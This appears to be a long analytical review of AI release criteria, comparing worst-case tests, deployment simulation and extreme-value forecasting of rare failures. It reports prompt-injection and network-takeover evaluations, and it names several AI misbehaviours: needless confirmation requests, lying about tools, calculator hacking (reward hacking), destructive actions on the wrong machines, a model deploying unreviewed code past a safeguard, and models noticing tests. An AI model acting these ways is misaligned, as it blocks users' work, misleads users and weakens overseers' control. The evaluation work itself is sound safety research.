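Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The figures for the preceding model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *System Card*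 (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the newer model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card.

Results for older models cover more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's success rates against Opus 4.5 at one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat took figures for Opus 4.6 from the model's system card, including a test of the model operating a computer through its graphical interface. The tests differ, so the table below does not show a trend across models. Its last column shows what the success rate would be if attempts were independent and each had the same chance of success in every test case, equal to the single-attempt rate.

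| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If all attempts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The measured rates are all lower than those in the last column, probably because some test cases are much harder to break than others. Opus 4.5 withstood 100 attempts in 37% of cases. If all attempts were equally likely to succeed, fewer than 1% of cases would have lasted that long. Opus 4.5 therefore lies somewhere between Model A and Model B from section 1. An attacker may never break one particular set-up, but will soon find a weak one if free to choose among many.

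A single-attempt success rate is a poor guide to the risk from either attacker. For Opus 4.5, the rate at 100 attempts is 13 times as high. Developers can also use these curves to measure how well their safeguards withstand repeated attempts. With Anthropic's extra protections switched on, the 200-attempt rate for Opus 4.6 fell from 78.6% to 57.1%, so a persistent attacker would still succeed more often than not.

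Anthropic's policy sets no maximum for any of these rates, so they inform its release decisions but are not a pass/fail test. Making them one would require choosing a number of attempts, a maximum acceptable success rate and a setting. The setting matters because Opus 4.6, which failed so often in the graphical interface, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

### The worst version of a model

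OpenAI applied worst-case reasoning before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. OpenAI therefore had to create modified versions to test.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the larger gpt-oss model further, both to stop it refusing requests and to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared it with other companies' open models and with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High capability level in both fields.

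One biology test shows why OpenAI didn't rely on the released version. On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model outscored the human experts. The modified model's overall results were less alarming. It was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and it trailed o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. In tests run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3. It scored below o3 on hacking tests, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

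OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model had not reached High capability in either field, and the company released the weights. A model can therefore pass a worst-case test if the highest capability testers can find is below the level of concern.

In this study, "worst case" refers more to the version of the model than to its single most dangerous output. The biology scores are mostly averages over many questions. The researchers counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts worked. They also tried several ways of using more computing power on each problem, but none improved the hacking scores by more than four percentage points.

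Wallace and colleagues list reasons why they might have underestimated gpt-oss's maximum capability, including small training sets and simple tools. Their comparison with other open models probably overstates the risk that gpt-oss adds, because they did not give those models similar training and so understated what an attacker could do with them. On most biology tests, some existing open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss, which made the added risk look small. However, they warn that a series of releases could each add only a little risk and together reach a dangerous level, so they recommend considering absolute risk as well.

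### Ever or usually

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from initial exploration to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens.

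Judged by the worst of ten runs, the model can take over this network, and no further testing could reverse that finding. The best estimate of its success rate is 30%, which implies that it does not usually succeed. That conclusion is much less secure, because the exact 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten runs is about 7% to 65%, so the true rate could be above one half. The average progress of 22 of the 32 steps suggests an attacker that completes most of the attack and then stops, but three runs completed all of it.

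AISI later tested a newer snapshot of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, which no model had done before. The best estimate is now that the model usually completes The Last Ones, whereas before it was that it usually doesn't. But the new interval (26% to 88%) overlaps heavily with the old one, so these results alone can't establish that the newer snapshot is better. Both snapshots completed the network at least once, so even this few attempts can answer the worst-case question of whether the model ever completes it, but not whether it usually does.

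An attacker who can start over after a failure would care about the worst case. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one takeover. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and ruin the next one. AISI's test network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that the attacker has already entered.

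A weakness of judging a model by its worst output is that this doesn't distinguish rare success from frequent success. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) describes a test of Claude Haiku 5.5 on known flaws in V8, the browser software that OpenAI also used to test Astra. With its safeguards off, Haiku 5.5 gained the ability to run code of its choice in four of 410 runs, or about 1%, so it can do this but usually fails. In a separate test of longer cyber operations, an early version completed 3.3% of the challenges, compared with 67.6% for the larger Opus 5.5.

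A criterion based only on whether a model had ever succeeded at such operations would treat the two models alike. Anthropic instead gave Haiku 5.5 lighter cyber safeguards than its more advanced models, though stricter ones than the previous Haiku had. That seems sensible when success is so much rarer, but it means Anthropic considered how often the model succeeds as well as whether it can.

### The verdict depends on N

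The main objection to the criterion is that the tester can change the verdict by changing N, the number of outputs sampled. The table gives the probability that a model passes a gate requiring zero failures, assuming independent outputs.

| True failure rate | 100 outputs | 1,000 outputs | 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | under 0.01% | practically never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
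| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A model that fails once in 1,000 outputs will probably pass a test that samples far fewer than 1,000 and almost certainly fail one that samples far more. A developer keen to launch therefore has a reason to keep the test small. A rule based on the worst output sets almost no standard unless it specifies how many outputs to sample.

Nearly every model would eventually fail if N were large enough, so making N as large as possible doesn't solve the problem. At normal settings, a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, including harmful text. For one request, Angell and colleagues estimate Phi-4's failure probability at five in a trillion. A tester would need 200 billion outputs to expect a single failure, and it wouldn't be sensible to block a release because of it.

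Evaluators can set N to the number of attempts a realistic attacker could make. Wallace and colleagues do part of this calculation for gpt-oss. They extend a curve fitted to their results and estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges. They consider that number feasible for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws on its own computers, where nobody sees the failed attempts. Needing that many attempts against live systems would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden. N should therefore be larger for searching public code than for attacking live systems, even with the same model and attacker.

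A developer that runs a model on its own servers also has some control over N, because it can limit how fast users send requests or close accounts that keep asking for forbidden help. If those measures reliably stop people after 50 attempts, a gate based on 10,000 attempts by one person is too strict. Nobody can impose such limits on published weights, and computing tends to get cheaper, so an N based on what a person can afford in the year of release may be far too low a few years later.

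This reply makes the criterion usable, but N must be much larger than the attacker's budget. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean outputs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who also makes 1,000 attempts succeeds 95% of the time. To be 95% confident that this attacker has no more than a 5% chance, testers would need about 58,000 clean outputs, or 58 times the attacker's budget. The ratio is the same for any budget if the outputs are independent. Testing at that ratio would be extremely expensive for long agent runs like AISI's, at 100 million tokens each.

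The number of attempts one attacker can make also doesn't cover everyone who might try. If 1,000 people each make 15 attempts and any success would be disastrous, the relevant number is 15,000 attempts. The developer then has to estimate how many people will misuse the model and how often, and the worst output in a test doesn't measure either.

Counting attempts also leaves out how good each attempt is. Opus 4.8's 0.5% rate for one attempt came from Gray Swan's benchmark. VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, a Gray Swan attack tool that adapted to the model succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards on. The rate without safeguards was 14 times the benchmark rate, even though N was one in both tests. A developer that fixes N must therefore also specify who is making the attempts and with what tools.

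## The case for judging a model by its failure rate in ordinary use

Whether a model passes a worst-of-N gate depends heavily on N. The average failure rate over the deployment distribution doesn't have this problem, because a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. But the main argument for basing a release decision on the average is that it determines how much total harm a model will do.

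### Expected harm and hand-picked prompts

For one kind of failure, the expected harm is

number of outputs × failure rate × average harm per failure

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will break the company's harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies, which would be about 8,600 violations a day if users received 100 million replies daily. A worst-of-N gate with a large N would fail both this model and one with half its failure rate, even though the second would produce about 4,300 fewer violations a day.

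Developers can partly account for severity by tracking each kind of failure separately and allowing a lower rate for the worse ones. They can also use different rules for behaviour and capability. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the model's lowest reasoning settings, to reflect the vast majority of usage, and its capability tests at maximum effort, to get an upper bound.

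Many safety tests use prompts chosen for their difficulty, so their failure rates are a poor guide to average behaviour. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, and the company warns that error rates on them don't represent average traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, gives GPT-5.1's failure rates both on these prompts and in real use. On the hard prompts, the model produced forbidden violent content 14.5% of the time and forbidden sexual content 6.6% of the time. In real use, the rates were 11.3 per 100,000 replies for violent content and 53.0 for sexual content. Hard prompts can therefore misrepresent which failures are most common, as violent content was about twice as common as sexual content in the test but nearly five times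 rarer in real use.

Hard prompts can also miss changes from one model to the next. Four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, passed every hard prompt on extremism, while the rate of extremist content in real use varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000.

The developer can also check a forecast of the average failure rate by measuring the real rate once the model is in use, and can then publish both numbers.

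### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues make such forecasts with a method they call deployment simulation. They pick user messages at random from conversations with a model that is already deployed, and keep each conversation only up to and including the chosen message (the prefix). The candidate model then writes the next reply. For example, if a user asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a lease and the researchers picked the third, GPT-5.4 would see the first two questions with GPT-5.2's answers, then answer the third itself.

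An automated audit searches the new replies for previously untracked kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers add any it finds to their list, then freeze the grader for each category so that they can't adjust it later to suit the results. The graders in this study were prompts for another language model, GPT-5 Thinking. The share of simulated replies that a grader flags is the forecast of that category's rate after release. Once the new model is released, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with it and compare the two rates.

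The forecast and the measured rate rely on the same graders, so they share any mistakes the graders make. If a grader misses half of all failures, the forecast can match the measured rate while both are half the true rate. False alarms also matter at such low rates. Wrongly flagging one in 20,000 harmless replies would add 5 per 100,000 to the measured rate, more than GPT-5.4's measured rates for extremism and self-harm. The researchers used graders that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, but acknowledge that these may be imperfect.

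The study covers 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or advice on violent crime. Most of the other nine concern honesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI learn from their data, and left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software.

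### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer may first want to know whether a failure will be more or less common than with the previous model. Among the kinds of harmful content that Challenging Prompts cover, 13 failure rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted seven (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where the models tied because none had failed. Across all 20 categories, including those without Challenging Prompts, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

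The difference was smaller when the researchers included changes smaller than 1.5-fold, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. Focusing on large changes makes sense because they matter most for safety, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the blog post that accompanied the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with this error would be 15 or 6.7. The published rates for GPT-5.4 alone also give a median error of about a factor of 1.5, but assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 would have given about the same median error.

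The table shows seven of the 20 categories and gives all rates per 100,000 replies. "Needless confirmation" means the model asks the user to confirm something instead of doing the task.

| Category | Measured rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
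| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools very well. That rate tripled, which nobody could have predicted from the rate in the previous model, GPT-5.2. But for fabricated facts, the most common failure, the simulation's prediction was less accurate than assuming GPT-5.2's rate would stay the same.

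Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates overall. They scored each forecast p against the K failures found in N conversations using

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

The score measures how surprising the result would be if the forecast were correct, so lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine more stable ones. It seems to add its own error, which matters most when rates change little.

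A second hypothesis was that the simulation would give better estimates than the hard prompts. To convert hard-prompt scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. The simulation did better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047).

That p-value needs some caution because of when the researchers made the forecasts. In its blog post, OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered, whereas Williams and colleagues call them "outcome-blinded". The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the following day, so the new forecasts were blind to the outcome. Once they had seen the results, the researchers found and corrected two errors, both favouring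 the simulation, in the figures for the rival methods.

| Version | p-value against the previous model's rates | p-value against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after changes to the simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made entirely before release did not beat either rival at the 0.05 significance level. Williams and colleagues caution against treating the final comparison with hard prompts as confirmatory.

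OpenAI then missed the next opportunity to check its forecasts, which were in the GPT-5.5 system card. By July 2026 it had changed the simulation so much that it said it could not validate them fairly, and it promised to make validating forecasts a priority in future. One of the best arguments for this approach is that its forecasts can be checked, but this has little value if the method changes before anyone checks them.

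### Where the errors came from

The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1 and is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what its developer intended. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The rate had more than tripled from GPT-5.2's 11.0, whereas the forecast implied a fall of about 85%.

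To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on two sets of prefixes. One set came from conversations with GPT-5.2, as in the forecast. The other came from real conversations with GPT-5.4, which existed only after release. If GPT-5.4 behaves differently in the second simulation than in real use, the cause must be the simulated environment, such as the tools or the software that runs the model, because the prefixes come from the same traffic. Any difference between the two simulations is due to the change in prefixes.

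The environment caused most of the largest errors. The researchers calculate that with a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5 times instead of 21 times. They suspect the main problem was running the model through different software from what ChatGPT uses, a mismatch they have since corrected. This is encouraging because engineers can fix such a mismatch more easily than they can predict how users will change.

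In the published rates for GPT-5.4, nine of the 20 forecasts were wrong by a factor of more than 1.5, all of them too low. A release gate that applied a maximum failure rate to such forecasts would therefore be more likely to let a bad model through than to hold back a good one.

Failure rates also change while a model is in use. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations as prefixes. Because of this variation, a model close to a fixed limit could pass on one week's traffic and fail on another's.

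OpenAI compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same prefixes, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. The largest statistically significant increase it predicted was in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. Failure rates on the hard prompts had been almost the same, at 5.6% for GPT-5.5 and 5.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories tested, so about one category in ten would appear to change by chance. It concluded that the model "meets our safety bar in this area", but did not say what rate would have been too high.

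### Simulating agents

Researchers can regenerate a chat reply fairly easily, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one run, and each result depends on the state of files and services at that moment. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

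They tested this on about 120,000 runs from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave another model a real run and a simulated one and asked it to identify the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean the model did no better than chance.

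OpenAI used the method to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave when employees used it for coding. It looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one real case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them and ran a destructive clean-up on three others. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' actual use. The check was useful, but it wasn't purely a forecast because some of the prefixes came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

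The forecast for the next model, Astra, was more favourable. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on the same 54,218 coding tasks, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The monitor flagged 73 severe actions by GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%) and 34 by Astra (0.063%). In one of the 34, Astra rewrote a script so that it could deploy unreviewed code past a safeguard. Astra's lower rate is a substantial improvement, but in the simulation its reasoning more often mentioned being tested than models' reasoning had in the original traffic. Section 9 discusses this problem.

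### Whether outsiders could run the test

Only the developer has access to recent private conversations, so an outside auditor would have to start with other data. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose compilers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the chats. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

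Failure rates estimated from WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for simulations based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. An auditor could use WildChat to tell a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but could not reliably tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 5,000.

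Predictions were much less accurate for failures linked to tool use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Their prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely related to agents as for the rest. WildChat contains little agentic work, and in about two-thirds of the conversations they sampled, the user wrote only one or two messages.

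Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which some of the graders use to judge whether the model meant to deceive. Williams and colleagues found that hiding the reasoning raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 2.5 times to 3.1 times, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for replies that conceal uncertainty.

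Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations designed to draw out serious misconduct. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. If ordinary conversations can predict the results of a search for severe failures, average rates are more informative than their critics suppose. But common, minor faults may instead account for much of a model's overall Petri score, and Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The order hardly changed when they repeated the comparison with a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

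### Rare failures and users who adapt

The most serious objection to relying on the average is that rare failures don't appear in the sample. OpenAI says in its blog post that its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The evidence is weak even at that rate, because by the rule of three, 200,000 replies without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 200,000.

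Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, the failure would happen about ten times daily.

Failures that nobody has thought to track must be more common still before the audit can be expected to find them. For the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations collected after release, the researchers set the limit at about 3 per 100,000. A new kind of failure at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample and almost certainly at least ten times, which they assume is enough for the audit to notice it. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4. The main evidence that it can find new failures comes from GPT-5.1, where it detected calculator hacking in a simulated deployment. But this test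 was retrospective, and the behaviour was relatively common.

The researchers accept the objection about rare harms. They present deployment simulation as a supplement to adversarial testing and targeted work on rare risks, and they suggest that future versions could oversample dangerous conversations and correct for the skew (see section 5). This is a reasonable answer for harassment or invented facts, where the harm builds up over many replies and the simulation can measure it. But a low average failure rate gives little reassurance about help with a biological weapon, so a developer would need a separate release criterion for that risk.

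People may also use a new model differently from the old one. The prefixes come from conversations with the previous model, including some that users abandoned when it refused. Those users might have continued with a more compliant model, but the simulation ends after one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Someone planning a crime also has good reason to use a temporary chat or opt out of sharing data, and the study excludes both. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, accepts that some unknown failures will inevitably appear only under the full range of real use.

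The researchers reply that changes in the prefixes caused much less error than the environment did, and that using more recent conversations should reduce that error further. That is good evidence for the modest step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If a new model can write working cyberattacks and its predecessor could not, people will soon send it requests they had no reason to send before, and old conversations will contain few of them.

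## The case for forecasting rare failures at the scale of deployment

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 queries, finds no failures, and releases it to users who send a billion queries a day. By the rule of three, the average failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.3%, or up to three million failures a day. Looking at the worst of the 1,000 outputs doesn't narrow this range, because that output was harmless too. Deployment simulation uses much larger samples but also misses the rarest failures.

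Forecasting can use information from a small test that the failure count leaves out. A tester who takes one output per query learns only whether that output failed, and it would almost certainly be clean whether the query's failure probability was one in 10,000 or one in a trillion. A tester who can measure these probabilities may find that the highest one rises as more queries are tested. It might be one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000. The model still hasn't failed, but if the trend continues, the queries sent by millions of users will include some on which it fails often.

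A release gate could limit the forecast risk, for example to a 1% chance of any severe failure in the first billion queries. The number of queries would be based on expected usage, so the developer would gain less from keeping the test small than it does with a worst-of-N gate. The developer could also fix a problem before any user ran into it. Whether such a gate would work depends on how accurate the forecasts are.

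### Three risks to forecast

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest failure probability among n queries. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%, so it includes only queries that routinely produce failures.

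A model can have a high aggregate risk even if the other two measures are low, because small probabilities add up over many queries. Jones and colleagues saw this pattern in their results.

All three can be calculated from one function, Q(n), the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds. Q(100) separates the riskiest 1% of queries from the rest, and Q(1,000,000) does the same for the riskiest one in a million. A test of 1,000 queries gives a direct estimate of Q(100) and a rough one of Q(1,000), but values for larger n have to be extrapolated.

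### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

The method first converts each query's failure probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and one half has 0.37. The score can be any real number, so an extrapolated score always converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a shorter record. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel family. In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. If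 S(ψ) is that share, then

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Write Qψ(n) for the score that corresponds to Q(n). By definition, a share of 1/n of queries scores above it, so

log(1/n) = a·Qψ(n) + b

Qψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

(The paper prints the last line with the wrong sign for b.) The researchers estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then insert the number of queries expected after release and convert the resulting score back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

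They expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with training. As developers train a model with more computing power, the logarithm of its prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. This analogy is a reason to try the formula, but only experiments can show that it works.

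As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the fitted line gives a probability of one in a million for Q(100) and one in 10,000 for Q(1,000). Then a is about −5.68 and b is about −19.5, which gives the following forecasts.

| Number of queries, n | Q(n), illustrative |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

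The first two probabilities are 10^−6 and 10^−4. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries brings the exponent a third closer to zero, from −6 to −4, then to −2.67, −1.78 and −1.19. The same line implies that one query in about 2.6 million will fail more than 10% of the time, and that there is a 74% chance of at least one failure in the first million queries. A tester who took one output for each of the 1,000 test queries would have had only about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

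The forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the line had given 1 in 30,000 for Q(1,000) instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for Q(100,000) would fall from 1 in 60 to 1 in 310, and the chance of a failure in the first million queries would fall from 74% to 28%.

### How the forecasts performed

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse harmful requests wrote 100,000 queries intended to draw out one fact. The researchers discarded queries that contained the answer, then calculated the probability that the model under test would reply with one particular sentence stating the fact. This calculation takes a single pass through the model, with no sampling, so they could measure extremely small probabilities with little compute.

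The test sets had only 100 to 1,000 queries, while the simulated deployments had up to 90,000 for worst-query risk and up to 500,000 for aggregate risk. The comparison baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test set and so depends mostly on ordinary queries, whereas the Gumbel method uses only the ten riskiest.

The table gives each method's average error on a logarithmic scale, converted into a factor. A tenfold error means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

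| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Aggregate risk | 19-fold | 330-fold |

Forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the reported figure is higher, at 86%. The average error of 47-fold seems hard to reconcile with the 72% figure. If both cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least about 2,500 on average. Such errors matter less than they appear to, because the probability of one exact sentence is usually tiny. In absolute terms, the average errors were all below two percentage points.

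The direction of the errors is more reassuring, because the Gumbel method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as the mark of an unbiased method, but even a forecast of exactly Q(n) would underestimate the riskiest of n queries 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one query exceeds Q(n). The method is therefore clearly cautious. A gate based on it would be more likely to delay a safe model than a gate based on OpenAI's deployment simulation, whose larger errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates.

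Forecasting one exact sentence is also artificial, since a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 outputs, and sometimes 500, from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries. They counted an output as a failure if it contained a keyword from the answer. The average error for worst-query risk was about 1.5-fold, compared with an error of about threefold from assuming that the riskiest test query would remain the riskiest after deployment. When no test query failed more than half the time but some deployment query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

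This result is the most relevant to a release gate because the researchers counted actual outputs. But it also has the shortest extrapolation, to at most 10,000 queries, and a gate would have missed a quarter of the problems.

The method also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular job) and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of 107 two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller, at 14 points against 18, in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. When the researchers combined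 answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well. The researchers also caution that a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do in an open-ended task.

### Measuring small probabilities by importance sampling

To extrapolate real failures, a tester needs the per-query failure probability itself, and measuring a probability of one in a million by ordinary sampling takes millions of outputs for each query. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling to reduce the number of outputs needed, and Angell and colleagues later developed a version of it for harmful outputs.

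They sample from a modified copy of the model that fails much more often, then correct for the modification. For each output x, they calculate the probability that the original model would produce exactly that text and divide it by the probability that the modified model would. This ratio is the output's weight. If k is the number of outputs, the estimate of the original model's failure probability is

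(1/k) × the sum of the weights of the failed outputs

Harmless outputs add nothing to the sum. The method works because the weight cancels out the modification. If the modified model produces a harmful text 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance of that text counts for only a thousandth.

Suppose a tester draws 500 outputs from the modified model and 200 are harmful. Of these, 150 have a weight of 1/10,000 and 50 have a weight of 1/1,000. The weights add up to 0.015 + 0.05 = 0.065, and dividing by 500 gives 0.00013, or 1.3 failures per 10,000 outputs. At that rate, 500 outputs from the original model would have a 94% chance of containing no failures.

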